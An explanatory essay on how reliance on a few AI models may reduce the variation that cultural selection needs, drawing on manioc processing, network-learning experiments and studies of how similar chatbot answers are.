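# Loss of variation when many people defer to the same few AI models

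## What does cultural selection need in order to work?

Many people now ask the same few AI models about ordinary tasks, such as putting a baby to sleep, feeding it, and deciding when to call a doctor. Each answer may well be better than a neighbour's, but the worry is about the population as a whole. Customs have often improved without anyone understanding them, because people did things differently and copied those who fared better. If nearly everyone follows the same few models, people may try fewer alternatives, and a mistake they all make may go unnoticed because nobody is doing anything different to compare with.

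This worry draws on the study of cultural evolution, a field that anthropologists, biologists and psychologists share. A practice is a way of doing something that people can learn from one another. A tradition is a bundle of practices and norms that a group passes on together. Cultural selection is the spread of some practices at the expense of others, either because people copy what works or because the groups that use them do better. It can happen without anyone planning or noticing it.

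Cultural selection needs people to differ in what they do, because it acts on variation, meaning the differences in practice among people or groups at a given time. The results also have to be visible enough to compare. The comparison needs no theory and can be as crude as noticing that the family across the river has healthier children, but it fails when a harm takes decades to appear or is so rare that no one connects it with its cause. Finally, people have to copy the better practice accurately enough to preserve it.

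### A custom that works for reasons its users do not know

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, made the example of manioc famous in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces long extracts from the chapter. Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that feeds much of the tropics. Its bitter varieties yield well on poor soil, partly because they contain compounds that release hydrogen cyanide, which keeps pests away. Fresh bitter roots often contain 100 to 500 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, according to *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots*, a review of food safety and processing, while the international limit for cassava flour is 10. Small doses over years can cause goitre and paralysis of the legs.

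In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash bitter manioc roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch to sit for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day. Henrich reports no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning among the societies of the Americas that have lived on bitter manioc for thousands of years.

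He then imagines a mother who tries to work out for herself which steps she needs. She concludes that the purpose is to remove the bitter taste, so she keeps only the boiling, which reduces the taste and also prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea that would have warned her. Dropping the other steps gives her more hours for her children, who fall ill years or decades later. Boiling usually leaves half the cyanide or more in fresh roots, according to the *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, probably because heat disables the root's own enzymes, which would otherwise break the toxin down. Henrich calls the full procedure "causally opaque" because the person who carries it out cannot readily infer what each step does.

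This mother would have done better to defer, meaning to follow advice without checking the reasons for it, than to reason for herself. But the justification for deferring is the custom's history, and its age is only a rough sign of that history. On Henrich's account, people over many generations learned from the more successful, prestigious and healthy members of their communities, so ways of preparing manioc that made families ill lost ground to ways that did not. A procedure that never had rivals has not been through this selection, however old it is. Even a procedure that has been through it may not be the best guide to what is true, moral or pleasant, because, according to the University of Notre Dame commentary, a process that favours survival need not favour those things.

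Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, dispute Henrich's reading of the manioc case. They argue that the laborious early steps have benefits anyone can taste, so only the final days of waiting need explaining. They asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist who did most of the primary research, whether the waiting changes the flavour. She replied that fermentation gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that Tukanoans prefer. The women therefore have a reason to wait that doesn't depend on faith in their ancestors. Mercier and Morin concede that the preference may be acquired, and they propose a tasting with people from several cultures to find out.

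The objection counts against the idea that people copy blindly, but the waiting still protects people who do not know that it does. If the taste for sour bread turned out to be universal, however, the protection could be a lucky by-product of that taste, not the result of selection between healthier and sicker families. Nobody observed such selection. The manioc story is best taken as a clear illustration of how selection could produce a wise custom, and as rather weaker evidence that it did.

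### Earlier statements of the idea

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill tied the authority of custom to competition among customs. He allowed that other people's customs are "presumptive evidence" of what their experience has taught them, and so have some claim to deference. But he cautioned that the experience may have been too narrow, that people may have misread it, that it may not suit the person now following it, and that someone who merely conforms gets no practice in choosing. He therefore called for "different experiments of living", in which people could prove the worth of a way of life by trying it.

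Two remarks in the same chapter bear closely on AI advice. It is the unlikeness of other people, Mill observed, that usually first draws a person's attention to the defects of his own type. And the conformity he feared was compatible with constant change, "provided all change together", as fashions in dress do. A population that follows a few AI models could be in that position. Its practices might shift with every new release, and at no moment would there be anyone to compare them with. (Mill's historical evidence, a contrast between a many-sided Europe and a stationary China, is much cruder than the argument it supports.)

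A century later the economist Friedrich Hayek, in *Freedom, Reason, and Tradition*, a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), described civilisation as the product of trial and error, and held that selection works through the imitation of successful institutions and habits. He thought that people could rightly submit to rules whose point they did not see. But he also required that individuals be able to break those rules, because the presence of people "simultaneously observing partially different rules" is what lets the more effective ones win. Where everyone must serve the same ideals, he argued, only the decline of the whole nation can show that the ideals were mistaken. (Whether selection among whole societies could then do the correcting is a further matter.)

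Hayek objected to coercion, and Mill objected to the pressure of public opinion as well. Nobody forces a parent to follow a chatbot's advice. But if everyone does the same thing, selection has no different practices to compare, whether people chose it freely or a law imposed it.

### The arithmetic of copying

A small formula makes the dependence on variation exact. Suppose that a share p of a large population follows practice A and everyone else follows practice B. The payoffs are wA and wB, and the average payoff is w = p·wA + (1 − p)·wB. If people copy in proportion to payoff, the share following A in the next round is p·wA/w. Subtract p, put in the expression for w, and the change is

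p(1 − p)(wA − wB)/w.

This is the two-practice case of the replicator dynamics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives the general rule and notes that at this level of abstraction it makes little difference whether the evolution is biological or cultural. Imitation alone is enough to produce these dynamics. Fontanari's *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) gives an elementary proof that the same equation describes a very large population whose members compare their momentary payoffs and decide whether to switch.

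Let A pay 2 and B pay 1.

| Share following A | Average payoff | Rise in A's share in one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.167 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

The better practice is twice as good in every row, but its progress ranges from fast to none because of the factor p(1 − p). Twice that factor is the chance that two people picked at random follow different practices, which is one half when the population splits evenly and about 2 per cent when 99 in 100 agree. Copying can lead to improvement only where people encounter others who follow different practices.

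Slow progress at 0.99 is harmless, since almost everyone already has the better practice. The danger is at the top of the table. With these payoffs the ratio of A's followers to B's doubles every round, so a practice that starts with one person in a hundred has a majority after seven rounds. But if nobody starts with the practice, nobody ever adopts it, because the formula has no term for invention and copying can't begin until somebody departs from the common way. A few dissenters can therefore have an effect far out of proportion to their number.

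The formula also assumes that people see the true payoffs, but in Henrich's story they do not. For the first several years, the mother who only boils her manioc looks better off than her neighbours, with the same meals and more free time. If the neighbours copy whoever looks better off, the shortcut spreads according to the same formula. The full procedure can win only if enough families keep using it long enough for the difference in health to show.

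### Two losses that can come apart

Monoculture, in which nearly everyone relies on the same source or does the same thing, threatens cultural selection in two ways. First, people try fewer practices, so they may never find a better one. Second, a practice loses its comparison group, the people who don't follow it, so it is harder to tell what the practice does.

These may sound like one loss under two descriptions, but a population can suffer either without the other. Picture a thousand households that prepare manioc in ten different ways, all of which leave out the two days of waiting. There is plenty of variety, and some recipes will beat others on taste or labour, but no household's health can show what the waiting would have done. Now picture a thousand households split evenly between two recipes, one with the waiting and one without. Only two practices are in use and a third, better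 than either, may go undiscovered, yet the comparison between the two could hardly be clearer. A remedy for one loss may thus do nothing for the other. Ten AI models that recommend ten different diets offer variety, but if all ten share a false belief about salt, that belief has no comparison group among their followers. (How such shared errors come to light at all is a question of its own.)

### Machines in the process

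*Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework for asking where AI affects culture. It defines machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and sorts its effects under variation, transmission and selection. In the paper, "transmission" means that a practice passes from one person to another. "Selection" means that some practices become more common because people adopt them more often, whether they do so after comparing results or for other reasons, such as popularity.

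Machines can add variation. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human player would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. The quality of professional play, which had hardly improved since 1950, rose sharply after the match, and players began to find moves that neither earlier humans nor AlphaGo had made. This case is encouraging, but Go is unusually well suited to cultural selection because every game ends with a result that both players can see. Most of what people ask a chatbot about has no such clear result.

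Chatbots affect transmission because people now learn from them much as they would from a teacher. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that a model could preserve knowledge that would otherwise fade, but could also distort the customs of communities that left little text to train on. Selection also changes when ranking algorithms determine what people see and when human ratings are used to train models.

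The paper suggests that AI models could make culture either more or less uniform. Market power and regulation might leave the world with "a small number of monolithic models" and less cultural diversity, while models that adapt to each user might instead split people into groups with little in common. The paper calls its list of possible effects tentative and leaves open how much diversity would be healthy. Its framework identifies what to study but doesn't predict the results.

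Later work has extended this idea. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that we cannot infer the consequences of bringing AI into human life from how well it imitates people. *Memetic Capture* (2026) raises the possibility that AI could replace people in producing, choosing and passing on culture. The two losses above could occur without such a replacement, because people could go on making every decision themselves and still all choose from the same few options.

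AI advice can deserve some of the trust we give custom. Language models learn from past and present human writing, so their recommendations about manioc may well reflect practices that outcompeted the alternatives. But those practices were tested only under old conditions. A new recommendation, or an old one in changed circumstances, still has to be tested against alternatives, which requires people who act differently.

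### Wording is not practice

Much of the research on whether AI makes people more alike, which researchers call homogenisation, looks at what people write. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) defines its subject as a loss of variation across a population in word choice, sentence construction and style. The experiment in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) uses a transmission chain, a standard method in cultural evolution research, in which each participant reworks the previous one's story. In one of its studies, a person takes a single stage of planning, writing, reviewing or revising, and AI agents take the others.

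Stories and sentences matter in their own right, but they can vary while practices do not. A chatbot might tell a thousand parents to lay a baby down in the same position and phrase it differently each time. Wording can also converge while practices differ, as when people who run their farms quite differently use the same stock phrases in their loan applications. Some sameness of wording is useful too, and *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* grants that shared conventions make writing clearer and reduce errors. A finding that AI-assisted essays resemble one another is therefore fairly weak evidence that practices are also converging, until somebody looks at what people do.

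## How much does variety help a group find better practices?

If everybody follows one practice, copying cannot improve it. To find out how much variety a group needs, and whether more is always better, researchers have changed who can see whose results. People who see fewer of their neighbours' results have less to copy, so different practices last longer. Some of these studies used students at computers, and others used simulated people following simple rules. None involved advice from AI models.

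### The virtual remedy experiment

The clearest experiment is in Derex and Boyd (2016), *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They put 144 students in Montpellier into groups of six and asked each player to design a remedy against a virtual virus. Each player started with six ingredients and chose three per attempt, with repeats allowed, which gives 56 possible remedies. Each remedy had a score, and players earned money according to their total score over 72 attempts.

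The ingredients belonged to two types, which the players did not know. Mixing types halved the score, so the best opening remedies used three different ingredients of a single type. These were worth 48 points, while the best mixture was worth 28. Whoever made a 48-point remedy received a new ingredient, A1 or B1, depending on the type. A1 made better remedies possible and could lead to A2 and then A3, while B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. Each line ended there, and a player could get further only by combining A3 and B3 in one remedy, which scored more than any remedy from either line alone.

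In half of the groups, every player saw the remedies and scores of all five others after each attempt. In the other half, the experimenters divided the six players into three pairs. For the first 36 attempts, players saw only their partner's results. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three attempts and then returned, until everyone had made one visit.

| Ingredients the group discovered | Fully connected groups (of 12) | Partly connected groups (of 12) |
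|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 | 11 |
| B3 | 4 | 8 |
| Both A3 and B3 | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that had both ingredients combined them. The experiment was small, with twelve groups on each side, but a split as lopsided as seven to none would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times.

The fully connected groups were ahead early in the game but then stopped improving. On average, they made their best remedy after only 35 attempts, halfway through the game.

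### How a group settles too early

This is premature convergence, in which a group agrees on one practice before exploring the alternatives well enough. Suppose a player in a fully connected group finds A1. The other five see the score and want it too. (In almost 70 per cent of cases, players took up a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery.) Six people are now looking for improvements on A1, so they find A2 sooner, which is why such groups lead at first. But nobody is working on B any more. A player who wanted to start on B would have to go back to the original ingredients and look for a 48-point remedy when the A remedies already scored more. Every improvement to A makes B less attractive to try, so the group eventually reaches A3 without a B3 to combine it with.

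The players acted sensibly in copying what worked, and cultural selection requires such copying. Players in the separated pairs copied in the same way, but a pair working on B did not see the higher scores of a pair working on A until halfway through the game. By then, the pair working on B often had something worth sharing.

Separation did not always help. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to follow the same line, so visitors had nothing new to bring. In the other two, the pairs had started on different lines, but contact came too soon. The pairs on one line saw that the other was giving better results and abandoned their own.

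Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress depended on joining two lines of development. The game shows how premature convergence happens, but not how many real problems depend on joining lines in this way. Derex and Boyd argue that much technology does. For example, a wheelbarrow joins a lever to a wheel, and a bench vice joins a screw to a lever.

Derex and Boyd's previous experiment, reported in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), did not include two lines of this kind, and separation mattered much less. Players combined raw materials into tools and used the tools to make virtual totem poles. Everyone in the partly connected groups of six built one, against 87 per cent in the fully connected groups, but the average scores, 1,275 and 1,461 respectively, were statistically indistinguishable. Playing in a group at all made far more difference. People who played alone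 averaged 181, and only 18 per cent of them built a totem pole.

### Fast sharing in simulations

Simulations had already suggested that fast sharing could have drawbacks as well as benefits. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), Lazer and Friedman modeled people as searching a landscape where each position is a possible solution and its height is how well that solution works. In models of this kind, a person moves to the position of a more successful contact if there is one, and otherwise tries a small change of her own.

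On a landscape with one hill, small steps uphill lead everyone to the top, and sharing gets them there faster. If there are many hills, small steps lead only to the nearest summit, which may be low. When everyone can see everyone else, the whole population soon gathers on the best hill anyone has found so far, and the others go unexplored. Lazer and Friedman compared a fully connected population with one in which people saw only those close to them, and the second did better in the long run, as Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) recount in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*.

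Bad luck can also make a group lose a better practice that it has already found. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), gives an example in which four medical researchers compare a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they all know. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one.

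The new treatment really is better, but both trials go badly. Each trial had a 0.4 probability of going this badly if the treatment was better, and 0.6 if it was worse. Since it is better, the chance of two such results was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. All four researchers hear both results and revise their estimates of the probability that the treatment is better. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Every estimate is now below one half, so nobody uses the new treatment again. Nobody will discover the mistake, because only using the treatment produces evidence about it. If the most hopeful researcher had known only about her own trial, her estimate would have been about 0.56, so she would have kept using the treatment and might have discovered that it was better.

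Zollman then simulated small groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. A ring, in which each person sees only two neighbours, settled on the better treatment most often. A fully connected group did so least often but was fastest when it succeeded. He also tried every possible network of three to six people and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability. After disappointing results from the new treatment, four times as many people changed their minds in a fully connected group of six as in the most reliable sparse one. In the sparse group, only a few people saw any given run of bad results, so somebody usually kept using the treatment long enough for its results to improve.

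*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes how Zollman extended the model in 2010. He let his simulated researchers hold a range of beliefs about how well the new treatment worked, and sparse networks still did better. Giving the researchers strong initial opinions also preserved variety, because it took more evidence to change their minds.

But Rosenstock and colleagues also found that sparse networks have an advantage only under narrow conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. A doctor who gave the new treatment to 1,000 patients could expect one extra success, while luck would typically move the count by about 16 in either direction. Rosenstock and colleagues tried larger differences, bigger batches of patients and groups of up to 100 people. Sparse networks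 had an advantage only when the group was small, the data came in small batches, and the two treatments were nearly equal. Otherwise, cutting links between people only slowed their learning.

This seriously limits Zollman's result, though perhaps less for household customs than for laboratory science. A family raises only a few children, and many practices affect their health only slightly or rarely. Parents who share their experiences may therefore often be in the difficult range, where a run of bad luck can lead people to abandon a good practice.

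Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021), in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, returned to the problem of joining two lines of invention. They simulated populations of 64, 144 and 324 people and ran each condition 5,000 times. In one version, every discovery immediately reached all of the discoverer's contacts. Fully connected populations were then about 65 per cent slower to combine the two lines than populations with a limited number of random links. In the other version, a discovery passed to one contact at a time, and the fully connected populations were only 3 per cent slower. (Both figures compare logarithms of the time taken, so they are not ratios of the number of rounds.)

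The damage seems to come more from a discovery reaching everyone at once than from the number of people each person knows. Advice from a source that everyone consults is closer to the broadcast than to the chain of private conversations. However, Cantor and colleagues caution that luck mattered more than the exact pattern of links, because repeated runs of the same partly connected network differed far more than the averages for different networks did.

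### Where close contact wins

Well-connected groups sometimes do better even on problems that look hard. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16, using a problem with features that supposedly favour slow communication. The groups with fast communication still did better.

Derex and Boyd think the type of problem explains the conflict with their own result. Mason and Watts's players were looking for the best spot on a map and could jump from any position to any other, so one lucky jump could get a group out of a poor area. In the remedy game, B3 was unavailable to anyone who had not worked through B1 and B2. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, held 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on complex statistical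 models, and the groups with slower communication consistently found better solutions.

The results also depend on how people learn from their contacts. Barkoczi and Galesic could make either fast or slow networks do better in the same simulation by changing the rule people used to learn from others. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) distinguishes copying, where someone adopts the best solution among her contacts, from collaborating, where she keeps her own solution and asks her contacts, who have different skills, what they would do next in her place.

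Akçakır and colleagues simulated groups of 16 on a landscape with many hills. When people mostly copied, a chain in which each person knew only the next in line did better than a fully connected group. When they mostly collaborated, the fully connected group did better. The best solution found by fully connected groups that only copied was worse than the best found by 16 people who never spoke, but their average was higher because everybody ended up with a fairly good solution. Both measures matter for customs, since the average determines how today's children fare and the best practice anyone has found is available for others to copy later.

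In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave groups of 16 a complex problem and varied how tightly each member's contacts were linked to one another. People in tightly knit networks gathered more diverse information but proposed less diverse theories about what it meant.

Isolation has a cost that the remedy game left out. Players there could learn any recipe with a click, whereas real skills are hard to pass on, and small groups may lose them, as in Henrich's model of skill accumulation. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, included such losses in a simulation. Populations that were fully connected kept their complex practices but produced too little variety to reach the most complex ones. Highly fragmented populations invented many things and could not hold on to the difficult ones. An intermediate degree of separation worked best. (The history of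 Go fits this pattern loosely, since *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports the most varied play after the Second World War when players formed many small communities.)

*The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that members of a BaYaka population in Congo collectively knew 32 medicinal plants, but no individual knew them all. If the households stopped talking to one another, each would be left with only the plants its own members knew.

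### Copying without thinking

So far, variety has come from people who pursue their own ideas. Miu and Morgan (2020), in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, found that people may do better not to use their own ideas on hard tasks. Preparing manioc was one of the examples they had in mind. In their simulation, each person learns a procedure with ten steps and ten options for each step, and an option's value depends on how well it fits the two steps before it. An option that is one place out of line with an earlier step keeps 98 per cent of its value on the easy version of the task, 61 per cent on the moderate version, and almost none on the hard version.

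Miu and Morgan simulated several ways of learning from the previous generation. With refinement, a person copies one predecessor's whole procedure and then uses her own reasoning to improve it. With recombination, she takes each step from one of several predecessors, favouring those whose procedures did well overall, and does no reasoning of her own. Other populations recombined first and then refined. Only some of the simulated people could foresee how a change would affect later steps.

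After 60 generations, the best results on hard tasks came from far-sighted people who had reasoned only in the first generation and whose descendants only recombined existing procedures. They did 12 per cent better than equally far-sighted people who also refined procedures, but the refiners did 2 per cent better on easy tasks. Refinement fixed the problem that a person could see but often made the result work less well with steps that others were using. Populations that both recombined and refined ended up with nearly identical procedures. Recombination alone left more variety, and the surviving options worked well together.

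The finding supports deference to several predecessors who differ from one another and whose own ancestors worked things out separately. If everyone had taken all ten steps from the same person, there would have been nothing to recombine. The people deferring could also see accurately how well each predecessor's procedure had worked, which Henrich's manioc-eaters could not do for years. Somebody also has to catch mistakes, because the populations that never reasoned suffered most when people miscopied one step in ten.

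### When variety pays

Zollman (2025), a handbook chapter on networks, concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe. Still, we can say roughly when the benefits of variety outweigh its drawbacks.

Variety helps a group find better practices only when the problem is hard, either because small improvements lead to a dead end or because good and bad options give similar results. If one way of storing grain plainly keeps the rats out, a household that keeps experimenting loses grain and teaches its neighbours nothing. Agreeing early is better in that case, and the groups that communicate fastest benefit first.

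Variety is also more useful when people can combine parts of different practices. Two ways of preparing a root may each contain a step that improves the other. A baby's sleeping positions cannot be combined, so keeping both back and front sleeping in use would allow a comparison but would not produce a better third position. Not every kind of variety is easy to combine, either. In Miu and Morgan's simulation, populations that only refined their procedures remained very diverse but did worse on hard tasks than populations that only recombined them.

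Finally, people need enough contact to spread what works. The populations where Cantor and colleagues' two lines met soonest were often slow to spread the result. Fully connected populations spread it fastest. Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps scientists on different paths can also delay their agreement on a successful theory. Alternating between separation and contact may ease this conflict. According to research summarised in *Collective cognition*, constant contact raises the average quality of solutions but lowers the quality of the best one, while intermittent contact keeps the benefits.

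There is probably no general answer to how much contact is enough. When Cantor and colleagues let discoveries reach all of a person's contacts at once, the best number of contacts per person was low in a population of 64 but high in a population of 324.

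## How many separate advisers do AI users have?

In the virtual remedy game, groups kept their variety when players learned from different neighbours. People who take advice from chatbots may all be learning from the same one. Two models that always give the same answer offer no more alternatives than one, so the effective number of advisers is a more useful measure than the number of chatbots. It is the number of fully independent advisers that would provide as much information as a given set of partly similar ones. For AI models, it is very probably more than one and well below the number of brands. Nobody can yet give an exact figure for everyday advice, partly because studies of similarity have measured quite different things.

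### Where people take their questions

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, grew from 1 billion users to 1.2 billion in two months, according to an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry reported in November in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). Fry also said that ChatGPT now receives about a fifth as many search-like questions as Google. That comparison is rough. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) points out that OpenAI counts every question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and that traffic data give a different picture. OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two services, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (Free Press Journal). The count also omits questions that ChatGPT answers without looking something up, which may include many requests for advice.

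Independent estimates of ChatGPT's market share differ widely. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that it had fallen below half for the first time by June 2026 (Ubergizmo, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Loses Majority AI Assistant Market Share*, 2026). Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that users were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. But another firm, Graphite, estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81 per cent of the roughly 76 billion sessions on six chatbots in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

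Both estimates could be right, because a few heavy users can produce most of the sessions. Suppose that 100 people use ChatGPT 20 times a month and another 100 use rival chatbots five times a month. ChatGPT then has half the users and 80 per cent of the sessions.

The gap between the estimates matters for variety. If 81 per cent of sessions are with ChatGPT, the chance that two sessions picked at random are both with it is 0.81 × 0.81, or about two in three. If its share is one half, that chance falls to one in four. (The chance that both sessions are with the same provider, whichever it is, then lies between one in four and one in two, depending on how the rest of the market divides.)

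The assistants' ranking is less uncertain than their shares. In December 2026, ChatGPT was still the most used assistant, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were gaining quickly, and xAI's Grok had largely stopped growing, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026).

Even these figures may overstate the number of advisers, since a company can put its own name on a chatbot that runs on another company's model. No reliable count of such products seems to exist, and their effect on the variety of advice is unclear. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether automated systems give the same person more similar outcomes when the systems share components. Sharing training data reliably had that effect, but sharing an underlying model gave mixed results, so two products that run on one model may still give different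 advice.

It is also hard to say how much of the traffic is advice. The best evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly of how similar models' answers are. It sorted 37,426 short English questions that people had put to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and found 26,070 that allow many good answers. A question could belong to several categories. Of the 26,070, 58.0 per cent asked for creative writing, 23.6 per cent for an explanation of a concept, 23.5 per cent for help in developing a skill, and 15.2 per cent for ideas. Skill development is the closest category to practical advice, but it does not separate questions about feeding a baby from questions about playing the guitar, and people's habits may have changed since. Still, even a small fraction of the questions from 1.2 billion users would be a great deal of advice.

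### Do different models give different answers?

Jiang and colleagues asked more than 70 models 100 of the open-ended questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They reported on 25 of the models in detail. Their settings were random enough that a model could answer differently each time.

They compared the answers using embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b/(|a||b|). It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

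Answers from a single model were very repetitive. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a question was above 0.8, whereas answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Switching models added limited variety, because the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Asked to describe some phone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

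These scores look less striking when the comparison is fairer. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that almost any two sensible answers to the same question will seem alike when compared with answers to different questions, which share no topic. They searched Jiang and colleagues' data for pairs of answers that responded to the same question with different ideas, such as one metaphor likening time to a river and another likening it to a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the ideas.

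In Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of pairs of answers had similarity scores above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the scores for different questions as only a reference for the scale.

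Readers can see what the metaphors about time have in common without using embeddings. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two main groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river and 13.6 per cent to a weaver. Of the answers from 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models, 90.2 per cent compared it to a river and only 3.3 per cent to weaving.

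The description of two groups is therefore wrong. But the corrected picture is hardly better for somebody who wants a second opinion, since most models offer the same first idea and the many alternatives are each rare. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so answers to other questions may vary more. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found that in two other domains, leading models often reduced a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

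People may be just as repetitive. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and Jiang and colleagues did not ask any humans for metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### How wide is the range of claims?

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted the claims in AI answers rather than comparing whole answers. The study, led by researchers at the University of Copenhagen, covered 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025 and 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They gave each system 200 differently worded requests per topic, then used other models to split the answers into about 70 million claims and group those that meant the same thing.

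They then calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use for counting species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims that fall in group i. The result is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. Four claims that each make up a quarter of the total give D = 4. If one claim makes up 85 per cent and three others 5 per cent each, D is only 1.8.

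By this measure, answers have become more varied over the years in three of the four model families, but not in Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5 was the most varied model, with an average of 2,621. A basic web search averaged 3,110, based on the claims on up to 40 of Google's top pages for the name of the topic. GPT-5 was therefore about 16 per cent less varied than search. (The University of Copenhagen's announcement of the results, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly gives this figure as 18.7 per cent, which is how much more varied search was than GPT-5.) Wright and colleagues regard the gap as a minimum, because their sampling probably understates the variety of the web pages.

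Models gave more varied answers when they could draw on web pages. The average D was about 940 without web pages and about 660 higher with them. Large models gave less varied answers than small ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text and so return to the same material.

The comparison with search concerns what a whole population could come across. If nearly everyone opens only the first result, they benefit little from the variety on the other 39 pages. Wright and colleagues also note that search engines now give prominence to AI-written summaries. A higher D is not always better, because false and irrelevant claims also raise it.

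A more serious limitation for counting advisers is that Wright and colleagues measured the variety of each system separately. Ten systems that each make 2,600 claims about a topic could all be making the same 2,600. The rise in variety means that people who share one model are less likely to hear the same thing, but it does not show that different models have become less alike.

The results by language may matter more for customs than the overall averages. For topics tied to eight countries, Wright and colleagues compared the models' English answers with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the answers covered a significantly wider range of claims from the English version than from the local one. The local range was not significantly wider for any country. Someone who asks in English may therefore never hear of a practice described only in the local language.

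### Why separate models might answer alike

Companies keep most details of their training secret, so the evidence about why models give similar answers is indirect. One likely cause is that developers draw on much of the same public web. A model that learns to predict text also learns which answers are common in that text, so models trained on the same pages will tend to favour the same answers. *Picking on the Same Person* found that shared training data makes outcomes more alike, which supports this explanation, although it studied an earlier generation of systems.

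Overlapping training text cannot fully explain why different models give similar answers, because that text contains plenty of disagreement. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) found in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* that models' output is much narrower than the training data available for the same task. For example, models wrote only positive reviews of books that had divided readers.

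Much of this narrowing seems to happen in post-training. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to answer questions helpfully. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026), a review of earlier research, concludes that studies have most consistently identified this second stage as the main cause of the loss of variety.

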